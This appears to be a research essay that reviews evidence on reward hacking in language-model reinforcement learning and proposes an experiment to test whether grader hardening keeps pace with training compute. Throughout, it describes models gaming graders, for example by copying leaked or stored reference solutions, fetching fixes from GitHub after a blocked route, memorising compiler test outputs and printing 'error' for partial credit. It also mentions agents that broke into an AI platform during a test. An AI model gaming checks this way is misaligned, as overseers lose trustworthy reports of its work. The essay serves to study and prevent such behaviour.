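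IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar routine for another large model. Its developers exclude confirmed hacks from training and add new rules to block the hacks they observe. This is sensible engineering, but it changes the policy's incentives, the environment and the data at once.

### A training run with 305 repairs

Xiaomi's hack agent eventually stopped finding exploits, but *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the team had to keep making repairs. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, in which up to nine copies share files and a message board and all receive the same advantage. The tasks came from 147 environments.

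The team had audited the environments before training. During the run, they audited the rollouts every one to three days, covering about 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code.

Many of these fixes had nothing to do with hacking. For each type of problem, Zarov and colleagues count the repositories that needed at least one fix. The counts add up to 334, but a repository can appear under several types. Of the 334, 118 concern reward hacks or badly designed rewards, and 216 concern other problems such as crashes, broken tasks and grading failures. The most common hacking problem, in 60 repositories, was that messages to the model revealed part of the reference solution or the hidden tests.

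Some repairs displaced reward hacking to another route. In the OpenSWE environment, the policy could find the official fix in the code's version history. After the team closed that route, the policy downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Because some tasks require network access, the team then had to build a more elaborate defence, which checks each request and blocks those that would reveal the solution.

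In another environment, the model had to write a C compiler, which the grader tested on a set of programs. The model could see the programs and had access to a working compiler. To stop it from memorising the outputs, the grader renamed the variables and changed the spacing before each test. One agent stripped out names and spacing and stored the correct output for each remaining pattern in a table. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Further changes to the programs, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the table fail on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues describe using new test programs for every build as the complete fix.

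This case supports each account in part. The policy got around a defence designed for this hack, as the structural account predicts. But generating new programs would defeat every table of stored outputs, so one broader repair could replace a long series of narrow ones. Zarov and colleagues likewise advise developers to "close the property, not the symptom".

Zarov and colleagues also found holes in a MiMo coding environment. In 519 of its 2,698 tasks (19%), the finished implementation was still on the main branch of the code inside the workspace. Xiaomi says it removed this kind of material before its own training. The tasks that Zarov and colleagues used may have been prepared differently, so their finding doesn't contradict the claim about Xiaomi's final run, but it shows how easily holes can remain in environments that others reuse.

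### How each account reads a steady flow of repairs

A defender of the fixable account can point out that 305 fixes is fewer than three per repository, even though the model was large and its training tasks were very varied. Many of the faults also belonged to a few types, so engineers could reuse their solutions. A defender of the structural account can reply that the policy, which Zarov and colleagues call "the most thorough auditor", found faults that the audit before training had missed.

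The total number of fixes isn't enough to choose between these readings, because when the fixes were made also matters. The table shows three hypothetical ways to spread 305 fixes over a run, with equal RL compute in each quarter.

| Quarter of the run | Falling | Steady | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 76 | 30 |
| Second | 70 | 76 | 55 |
| Third | 25 | 76 | 90 |
| Fourth | 10 | 77 | 130 |

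The falling pattern suggests that the developer is running out of reachable holes to fix. In the rising pattern, repairs grow faster than compute, as the strong structural account predicts. The steady pattern fits the strong fixable account, although it may look like evidence for the structural one because the repairs never stop. If each fix takes the same effort, the total effort spent on hardening then grows in exact proportion to training.

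Counting fixes per unit of compute would still not be enough for Avalon-M1, because the team added some environments partway through and raised the time limit for each attempt as training progressed. A late fix may therefore reflect a new environment or a longer task rather than further optimisation. A useful count would start when the team added each environment and give fixes per unit of compute separately for each environment and time limit.

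The severity of the holes also matters, but a simple count treats a hole that one session exploited the same as one that many did. In an environment where the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. If holes found late were as widely used as this one, hardening would be falling behind, but if each affected only a few sessions in 10,000, the hack rate could stay negligible while the list of fixes grew.

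Finally, one would need to know how often hacking recurred in repaired environments and how much work each further repair took. Unrelated faults that each take an hour to fix would favour the fixable account. Repeated repairs to the same environments, each taking more work than the last, would favour the structural one. The move from deleting version history in OpenSWE to checking every network request is an example of such an increase, but the request checker also served other environments, so the work of building it was shared among them.

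### Comparing finished models on the same tasks

Testing finished models on a common benchmark removes some of these difficulties, because every model gets the same tasks and the same detector. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step work such as analysing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. In one task, the model had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file where the grader stored the answers and copied them in two calls.

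Thaman classified a run as an exploit if its log showed behaviour such as reading the grader's files, changing a test or inventing the results of a skipped step. Unlike the hack rate, the exploit rate includes exploits that earned no reward. It ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its architecture and pretraining with DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of 0.6%. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. The gap could mean that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to exploit graders, but it could also mean that the examples taught V3 normal working habits that R1-Zero never learned. Thaman acknowledges that the models differ in their whole post-training and calls the comparison observational.

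The samples are also small. Each model attempted 240 separate steps and 35 chains of linked tasks, and the published confidence intervals fit a total of 275 attempts. If that is the total, V3's rate reflects about two exploits and R1-Zero's about 38. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but the more detailed figures deserve caution. Thaman gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in the four task families, but one exploit in a family would be more than 1% of the attempts described for it.

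Thaman then hardened the environments by checking each step and the format of the outputs more strictly, randomising intermediate results and restricting access to files. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Task success barely changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. Part of the drop was guaranteed, because a model can't read an answer file that is no longer there. More importantly, Thaman did not retrain any model on the hardened tasks, so the result shows that existing models found few of the remaining holes, but not how many a model would find if training rewarded it for each one.

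The exploit rate rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, which had more data and tighter limits but the same available exploits. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, although Thaman notes that the second increase is not significant by itself. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls, up from 12. Companies usually give stronger models harder work, so exploit rates could rise from one generation to the next even if the graders had no more exploitable flaws.

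The benchmark's trend also depends on how one orders the models. Within each company's range, Thaman finds more exploits in the models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Among the OpenAI models, the rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But for Anthropic, the comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, and the newer Sonnet 4.5, at 0%, so the rate falls in order of release.

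### What system cards report

AI companies publish new models with system cards, which describe safety tests and their results. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following hack rates on tasks with no honest solution.

| Test | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
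| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row. If all four coding figures came from samples of equal size, the smallest size that fits them is 40 attempts. With 40 attempts each, the drop from 45.0% to 37.5% would be from 18 hacks to 15, which could easily be chance. The rates are also much higher than one would expect in ordinary training, where the model can solve many tasks honestly instead of hacking.

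Figures for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models use a different denominator, training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the June card, about 24% of these episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and the card describes 6% as actively exploitative. Because these figures come from training, they are closer to the hack rate than results from a test on impossible tasks. But they cover only environments selected for their high risk, and a model can be aware of a grader without exploiting it.

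None of these figures can be combined to show a trend. Luo and colleagues' results for SWE-bench Pro can't be added to them either, because those results cover only passed tasks and the conditions changed between runs.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reported the best result yet on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had also broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The new tests are probably better at revealing hacks, but they make it harder to compare Opus 5.5 with earlier models.

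OpenAI reported a more striking improvement for GPT-6 Astra. One of its tests tempted models to cheat on hard problems, under conditions like those that preceded an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The news site Transformer reports that Astra cheated in 0.0% of cases. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, said he wasn't encouraged to see specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra.

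His doubt is reasonable, because a company that has just had an incident will work hard to prevent that particular behaviour. The resulting model may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the incident. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about which tests it had built after training and how this test related to training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

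A test with too few attempts can also miss rare cheating. A policy that never cheated in 10,000 attempts could still have a true cheating rate of 0.03%, and at that rate it would cheat about 1,500 times in a run of five million rollouts.

### When cheating counts as success

Hacks also distort measurements of capability, which researchers need in order to plot hacking against it. The evaluation organisation METR summarises capability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Thaman points out that the original 2025 study behind this measure had no check for hacking, so a model that cheated successfully would have received a higher score.

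An evaluator who does detect cheating has to choose how to count it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Task length | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If cheating counts as failure, the model passes half the time on 4-hour tasks, so its horizon is 4 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is 16 hours. If the evaluator discards attempts that involved cheating, the pass rate is 59% on 4-hour tasks and 47% on 8-hour tasks, so the horizon is about 6.6 hours. The same behaviour gives estimates that differ by up to a factor of four.

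None of the three ways to score cheating is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves a biased sample if the model cheats mainly on tasks that are hard for it. If one company counts cheating as success and another counts it as failure, a graph of hacking against capability can show a trend that is due only to the difference in scoring.

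### What changes between releases

Suppose a company reports a hack rate of 8% for one model and 2% for its successor. Several differences between the two releases could have contributed to the drop.

| Change | Possible effect on the reported rate |
|---|---|
| More RL compute | Raises it by bringing rarer holes within reach, or lowers it by improving honest solutions |
| New pretraining data or examples | Lowers it if developers filter out demonstrations of hacking, or raises it if they add some by accident |
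| Hardened graders and environments | Lowers it by closing known holes |
| Penalties for confirmed hacks | Lowers it by discouraging hacks, or by teaching the policy to hide them |
| A different detector or definition | Moves it in either direction without any change in behaviour |
| Harder tasks or a new test | Raises it if honest solutions become more difficult to find |

One comparison can't separate six causes, and more releases wouldn't help much if the company always increased compute and hardening together, because that pattern would appear whatever the underlying relationship. Researchers would need some runs that increase one and hold the other fixed, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for those.

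Company spending also differs from the hardening requirement, because a careful developer will spend more than the minimum to avoid a ruined training run, which costs far more than extra repairs. If spending on hardening doubled between two releases, the requirement might have doubled, or the developer might have become more cautious. Xiaomi's grading bill of about $330,000 is ambiguous in the same way, because Xiaomi did not test whether half as much grading would have been enough.

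An outside evaluator may test a different model from the one whose training a company reports. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one released.

Companies also choose which runs to publish. Xiaomi is unusually open, with a public training log and an analysis of interruptions. Yet its curve of confirmed hacks covers the final run, and it gives examples of hacking in its early experiments but no rates. Suppose ten developers each begin a large run with the same level of hardening, and hacking gets out of control in three. Those three stop, repair their environments and start again. All ten eventually publish a run with little hacking, so a reader would conclude that hardening had worked every time. The reader would not see the three abandoned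 runs, which contain the best evidence about how much hardening was too little.

Safety concerns give companies another reason not to leave exploitable flaws in a large training run. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to hack in production coding environments led models to misbehave more widely, including through sabotage and pretending to share the developers' aims. Later studies with openly available models had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues found some misalignment of this kind, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to hack without becoming egregiously misaligned. Because of this risk, a company that deliberately trained an unhardened copy of its best model would have to treat that copy as potentially dangerous, which makes the missing comparison more expensive as well as commercially unattractive.

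## What experiment would separate the two accounts?

To separate the two accounts, an experiment has to increase RL compute and hardening together, because the strong claims conflict over how much hardening a longer run needs. Nobody has published such an experiment. The design proposed below combines parts of existing studies, and its numbers would need adjusting after a pilot.

### Three run lengths and three budgets

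The shortest run has 200 steps with 16 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, for a total of 51,200 rollouts. The other runs are 4 and 16 times as long. The longest has 819,200 rollouts, about 15% as many as the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.

The hardening budgets, B, 4B and 16B, increase by the same factors. A pilot determines B, the smallest budget that keeps the hack rate under 1% in the shortest run. Each budget covers model fees, computing time and paid human hours. The table shows the hardening budget per unit of training, relative to the shortest run with budget B.

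| RL compute | Budget B | Budget 4B | Budget 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 4× | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| 16× | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |

Along the diagonal of ones, hardening grows in proportion to training. The strong fixable account predicts that the hack rate stays under 1% along the whole diagonal, and the strong structural account predicts that it doesn't. If the curve of hardening effort against compute has a slope of 1.5, the longest run needs 64B of hardening, four times what the bottom-right cell provides. If the slope is 1.1, it needs about 21B, and the experiment could easily miss a shortfall that small.

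Every run keeps a constant learning rate, so the experimenters can take measurements for all three lengths from one long run. With two starting models, the design needs six runs to fill its 18 cells. Both models come from the same original and learn from the same number of examples, but about 1% of the seeded model's examples exploit a grader. These examples cover only half of the kinds of hole that the experimenters plant in the tasks, so the other half can show whether a hacking habit extends to holes that nobody demonstrated.

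Another arm spends B on hardening before training and the remaining 15B as rollouts accumulate, so its total matches the 16B runs and only the timing differs. Timing could matter because a policy in training tests the graders more thoroughly than an advance audit does. In Zhang's study, training rollouts exposed weak tests on 74 tasks that the advance audit had rated clean. A rollout that leads to a repair keeps its reward, so this arm changes the environments without adding a penalty for hacking.

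### What stays fixed and what varies at random

The experimenters repeat the whole set of runs in several blocks. Runs within a block share the same random draws, so the experimenters can compare them in pairs.

| Same in every run | Depends on the cell | Drawn afresh for each block |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and prompts | Starting model | Order of the tasks |
| Rollouts per task and learning rate | Hardening budget | Which tasks contain which planted holes |
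| Hardening method and the model that carries it out | Number of rollouts | Repairs that the hardening process happens to find |
| Gold measure | Timing of repairs | Random seeds for training |

The hardening process has to run separately in each block. If all blocks used the same repaired graders, one lucky repair would protect every run, and the results would look more reliable than they are. Within a block, the process runs once up to 16B and saves copies of the graders at B and 4B.

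Hardening half of the tasks in a single run and comparing the two halves would take less compute, but the halves would not be independent. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment showed that a reward on one task changes the policy's answers on the others. A hack that earns reward on the unhardened half could spread to the hardened half, and its failures on the hardened half could suppress it in both. Each budget therefore has to apply to a whole run.

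The task pool also needs enough hard problems to last through the longest run, because a policy that can honestly solve every problem gains little from hacking. Lyu and colleagues defined hard problems as those that the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and that rule would work here too.

### Planted holes of known difficulty

Experimenters should plant some of the holes themselves, so that they know where those holes are and how hard they are to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for this. The method wraps text-based games in a mock file system and plants four kinds of hole: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions, and a file that inserts text into what the opponent sees. The wrapper handles every action, so a program can detect the use of a hole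 without a human or language model interpreting the record.

In one experiment with the word game Wordle, the solution was kept in a file hidden at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and its key was in a separate folder among many decoys. Hacking became less common as the file became harder to find, but the rate of decline varied by model. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other. The difficulty of a loophole therefore has to be measured on the model that will train on it.

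*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named "admin", and file watchers log every read or write. When given no instruction about hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of its attempts.

Opening a file is not a hack in the sense used here, since a model may open it only to see what it contains. And if a model copies the reference solution, its work is correct and would pass a gold measure of correctness. The planted solution could instead contain a distinctive mistake that the weak grader accepts. A copy would then be recognizable and would fail the gold measure.

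The experimenters can use Lyu and colleagues' data to choose how rare the planted holes should be. In their main runs, a pattern had earned reward between 234 and 804 times before it took hold. If 500 is typical, a hack that the starting policy uses once in 100 rollouts will take hold towards the end of the shortest run. A hack used once in 400 rollouts will do so towards the end of the middle-length run, and one used once in 1,600 towards the end of the longest. Hacks may take hold earlier than these estimates, because they become more common as training reinforces them. The experimenters could plant holes at all three rates, and at once in 6,400 to include some hacks that probably won't take hold in any of the runs.

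### Why planted holes are not enough

A file watcher detects only access to the file it watches. Roth and colleagues describe the command-line version as "sound but not complete", meaning that every alarm reflects a real access, but a model can exploit some other weakness without setting one off. Their rates are therefore lower bounds. The method for games also depends on the original environment having no faults, which researchers studying hardening can't assume.

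*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly recommends reporting how much cheating canaries catch, and how often they raise false alarms, separately from task accuracy. Canaries are test items built to reveal cheating. One type has a deliberately wrong answer in its answer key, so a model that gives this answer may have seen the key. However, a selective exploit can avoid the canary, and an unrelated bug can trigger it.

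One could try to estimate the number of unknown holes from the planted ones. Suppose hardening closes 40 of 50 planted holes and 60 unplanned ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, it has also closed 80% of the unplanned holes, so there were 75 and 15 remain. But designers can only plant holes they have thought of, and the others may be harder to find. If hardening closes only 20% of the unplanned holes, there were 300 and 240 remain. The data from planted holes are the same in both cases, so they can't show which estimate is right.

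Models can also rank differently on different kinds of hole. Roth and colleagues ran four models on their command-line tasks and on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the command-line tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a low rate on one kind of planted hole is weak evidence about other kinds.

The experiment therefore needs people to inspect a random sample of rewarded rollouts, including those that passed every automatic check. These auditors shouldn't know which run a rollout came from, how long the policy had trained or what any detector concluded. Lyu and colleagues ran a small blind audit of this kind. Their automatic gold checker matched the human verdict on 195 of 200 responses, and all five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format.

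### Why a training detector can't be the judge

The arm with continuing repairs needs detectors to find new hacks during training. Those detectors can't also measure the result, because training changes the mix of hacks they have to detect. Suppose a detector catches 90% of rollouts in which the policy tampers with tests but only 10% of those in which it copies a leaked answer. Before repairs, 9% of rollouts tamper and 1% copy, so the detector reports a hack rate of 8.2%. Repairs based on its alarms stop the tampering, but copying rises to 6%. The detector now reports 0.6%, a drop of 93%, although the true rate has fallen by only 40%, from 10% to 6%.

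A detector doesn't always deteriorate in this way. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that reads a coding model's internal activations as it writes, and used the detector's score as a penalty in GRPO. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate. Jiang and colleagues could establish that it was still accurate only because their labels came from a separate judge model and hidden tests, which the detector had no access to.

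The gold measure should score every rollout without influencing training, as the exact grader did in Arunkumar and colleagues' runs. The people and models that harden the grader must not see the gold measure. Otherwise they could copy it into the grader, and the experiment would no longer measure how much effort hardening takes.

### How many audits does one run need?

The calculation for rare holes also applies to audits. If n random rollouts contain no hack, solving (1 − h)ⁿ = 5% gives an upper bound on the hack rate h at 95% confidence. The bound is about 0.1% for 3,000 clean rollouts and about 1% for 300.

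Both figures assume that auditors recognise every hack. The organisers can test this by mixing known exploits into the sample. If the auditors catch 80% of them, the bound from 3,000 clean rollouts rises to about 0.125%.

False alarms are a bigger problem at such low rates. In a blind audit of 305 coding attempts, Jiang and colleagues' human reviewers agreed with the existing labels 97% of the time, which is good by the usual standards. But if auditors wrongly flagged 3% of honest work, 300 honest rollouts would produce nine false alarms, enough to put a run with no real hacks over a 1% limit. A rollout should therefore count as a hack only if the auditor can supply evidence others can check, such as an input on which the program fails or a log entry showing where the answer came from.

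To decide whether a run's hack rate is above the 1% limit, the experimenters could sample 600 rollouts from the last tenth of the run and count it as above the limit if at least six are hacks. This test would miss a run with a true rate of 2% about 2% of the time, and wrongly flag a run with a true rate of 0.3% about 1% of the time. Only rewarded rollouts can be hacks, so if half of the rollouts are rewarded, people need to inspect about 300 for each measurement.

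### How many seeds does the comparison need?

Hacking tends either to take over a run or to stay rare, and auditing more rollouts from one run doesn't show what will happen in the next. A hack took hold in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 21 runs with seeded models and hard problems. The block is therefore the independent unit, however many rollouts each run contains.

With five pairs of runs, an exact test considers the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs for the differences if the treatment made no difference. Even if all five differences point the same way, the one-sided p-value can't be below 1/32, or about 0.031. For example, correctness collapsed in all five of Moya and colleagues' runs, and a sign test on those changes gives 0.031. If only four of five differences point the same way, the p-value rises to 0.19.

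The main comparison is between the two ends of the diagonal, the shortest run with budget B and the longest run with budget 16B. It uses the seeded model because a policy that never finds a hole tests neither account. The test compares the number of blocks in which only the long run crosses the 1% limit with the number in which only the short run does. If no short run crosses the limit, five long runs must cross it for a p-value below 0.05. If one short run crosses it alone, seven long runs must cross it alone.

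Suppose the strong structural account is right, half of all long runs cross the limit, and short runs never do. The chance of at least five crossings is 3% with five blocks, 36% with eight and 81% with twelve. Twelve blocks are therefore enough for the usual standard of 80% power.

Evidence for the fixable account requires more runs. If none of the 12 long runs crosses the limit, the true share of long runs that cross it could still be as high as 22%, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. Lowering that bound to 10% requires 29 long runs without a crossing. The experimenters can add the other 17 only if none of the first 12 crosses the limit. The added runs can't produce a false result in favor of the structural account, because the test for growth ends with the first 12 blocks.

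The experimenters also need to know whether hardening hurts honest performance. Zhang's five pairs gave a 90% interval of 0.58 to 0.80 points on either side of the estimated difference in held-out scores. If the new runs vary as much, twelve pairs would have about an 80% chance of detecting a loss of just over half a point.

The main comparison needs only two long runs per block because the run with budget B also shows what happens when hardening doesn't increase with compute. Running all eight versions in four blocks and only these two in the other eight blocks takes 48 runs, or 39.3 million rollouts. That is about twice as many as Deng and colleagues collected in roughly 9,000 GPU-hours, so similar coding tasks would take about 18,000 GPU-hours. Judging by Lu and colleagues' runs, tasks with tools could take six to ten times as long. People would also have to inspect about 7,200 rollouts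 for the main comparison, which would take 600 hours at five minutes each.

### What each result would mean

| Result in the longest runs | Which account it favours |
|---|---|
| Hacking stays under 1% with budget B or 4B, although the policy exploited open holes earlier. | Strong fixable. The hardening requirement grows more slowly than training. |
| Hacking crosses 1% through new holes, even with 16B and with continuing repairs. | Strong structural. The requirement outgrows compute over this range. |
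| Hacking crosses 1% with B and 4B but stays under it with 16B, spent either in advance or during training. | Strong fixable, because the cost stays proportional. It also supports the weak structural claim that hacking returns when repairs fall behind. |
| The policy never earns reward through a hole, even with budget B. | Neither. |
| Hacking stays low, but the policy doesn't improve or the grader rejects honest work. | Neither. |

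People would probably argue most about the third result, because repairs that never stop can look like evidence for the structural account even when the effort they take grows only in proportion to the number of rollouts. If only the continuing repairs succeed, training supplied information that advance hardening lacked. The log of repairs would show whether the effort per rollout rose.

The fourth result is easy to mistake for success. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports small pilot runs of a method for preventing reward hacking, with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. Some runs showed no hacking, but the paper notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The planted holes that budget B leaves open guard against this mistake. If the policy never uses even the ones it should reach within 51,200 rollouts,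 the experiment has not tested hardening. Records of failed attempts also help by showing that the policy was searching.

Comparing the two starting models would also show whether cleaning the training data replaces some hardening or only delays hacking.

### Can either side redefine its claim afterwards?

If the experiment finds no hacking, a defender of the structural account can say that hacking would have returned at 100 times the compute, and if it does find hacking, a defender of the fixable account can say that better engineers would have found the holes. Either reply might be true, and no finite experiment can rule it out. But both replies are harder to fall back on if people from each side sign a statement beforehand of what they expect in each cell. Anyone who then appeals to a longer run or a better hardening method has to say how much longer or better, and the next experiment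 can test that prediction.

Predictions about reward hacking can be specific enough to be proved wrong. Before ten of their runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions of which pattern would take hold first and within what range of steps. They named the wrong pattern in one run, and in the other nine the hack began within the predicted range.

The signed statement should also specify who may change the definition of a hack. Zhang's preregistered audit is a useful precedent because each revision of its rules could only reduce the number of confirmed errors, which would weaken the study's own claim that the tests rewarded wrong code.

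### Can small models speak for large ones?

The success of Deng and colleagues' simulator suggests that some of the dynamics carry over between model sizes, but it isn't evidence about loopholes that only a larger model can exploit.

Larger models may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang asked two frontier models to tell wrong programs that pass weak tests from correct ones. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked a random wrong program as more suspect than a random correct one 89% of the time when a small model had written the code, but only 62% of the time when it had written the code itself. The other model did about equally badly on the programs DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written, so bias towards its own work doesn't seem to be the reason. The comparison involves only two models and basic Python problems, and the programs differed between the conditions.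 Still, the result suggests a gold measure that works for a small policy could miss hacks by a large one.

The best reply is to repeat the main comparison at two or three model sizes, with a fresh audit at each, and check whether the requirement grows faster for larger models. If it does, a favourable result at small scale would not be reassuring. An unfavourable result might not hold for larger models either, because they may solve more tasks without reward hacking and developers can use them to harden the graders. Only developers of large models can check whether the pattern measured in small runs continues.

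### Are tasks with a perfect gold measure too unusual?

When an exact check exists, a developer would normally use it as the reward, and reward hacking would disappear. So hacking matters most in work that nobody can check exactly. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring made their results less general.

They also tested whether the habits learned there carry over. They converted 14 real, publicly available access policies into tasks with exact scoring and gave them to a model that had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The padding persisted, although it didn't show in an aggregate score. The models learned little from training on the real policies because the tasks were too easy. The hack transferred to more realistic material, but only within one narrow kind of task.

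The proposed experiment should use two groups of tasks. One has an exact gold measure that the hardening team can't see. The other is ordinary software work, where the gold measure combines hidden tests with human audits. If the requirement grows at a similar rate in both, the exact tasks are a reasonable guide to the software tasks. If it grows only in the software tasks, reward hacking may be fixable in the exact tasks and structural in software work. The conclusion would not extend to essay writing or scientific research, which may differ from software work.

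### Thresholds to register in advance

The main thresholds could be the following.

1. The hack rate in the last tenth of a run must stay under 1%, counting planted and unplanned holes.
2. A hardened grader must accept at least 95% of a stored set of known honest solutions, and the policy must improve on held-out tasks. Runs that fail either condition support neither account.
3. The result favours the strong structural account if the main comparison gives a one-sided p-value below 0.05 and at least half of the confirmed hacks in the long runs use holes that the shortest runs had not exploited.
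4. The result favours the strong fixable account if none of 29 long runs with budget 16B crosses the limit, provided that the policy exploited open holes in at least half of the long runs with budget B.
5. Anything else counts as undecided, and the experimenters publish the estimates and intervals.

These limits are conventions. A developer who worries about sabotage may want a hack rate far below 1%, and would need many more audits to confirm it. The fourth condition is also hard to meet. If 2% of long runs cross the limit, the chance that all 29 stay within it is only 56%.

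### A cheap first version

Researchers could test the main comparison on a small budget with Lyu and colleagues' setup, because it already combines a flawed language-model grader with an exact gold measure. To harden the grader, they would add rules or instructions and check that it still accepts honest answers.

In the earlier study, a run of 76,800 rollouts took an average of 4.8 hours on one GPU. The new experiment would compare run lengths of 19,200, 76,800 and 307,200 rollouts. Its 12 blocks, each with two runs of the longest length, would take about 460 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as the whole earlier study. Displacement should appear quickly, because blocking the winning pattern in two of the earlier runs delayed the first hack by only 10 and 20 steps. Because the gold measure is exact, a blind audit of a few hundred responses would be enough to check it.

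Before training, the experimenters should sample the starting model and calculate each known pattern's exposure, which is its expected number of rewarded uses per step. If no pattern comes near the lowest exposure that led to hacking in Lyu and colleagues' main runs (about 1.9), the experimenters will probably find nothing, and the run isn't worth starting.

This version leaves out tools and file access, where many of the worst holes occur. It could still show whether proportional hardening fails even in a simple case, and it would give the first estimate of how much the requirement varies between blocks.

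### What laboratories could release without a new run

Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace the company's ability to filter or fix them. This is close to what the strong structural account predicts, but the underlying records would be more informative than the statement. An AI company could publish several kinds of data from runs it has already finished.

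- A log of repairs would give the environment, the date the company added it, the number of rollouts before each repair, the hours of work, and how many rollouts had used the hole.
- A random sample of rollouts from evenly spaced points in the run would let outsiders audit what the company's detectors missed. If the rollouts are confidential, auditors could inspect them on the company's premises.
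- Old rollouts rescored with the final graders would show how many hacks had earned reward before anyone noticed them. Where the company stored the files, this requires no training and little computation.
- The company could release the same records for runs that it abandoned.

Researchers could use the log to check whether the hours of repair per million rollouts rise within each environment. Rescoring the whole run with one grader would avoid some of the confounds in company data, but not all. If the final grader rejects many of the early passes but few of the late ones, the repairs worked against the holes the company knows about. The random sample would then show whether the late passes contain hacks that no version of the grader has caught.
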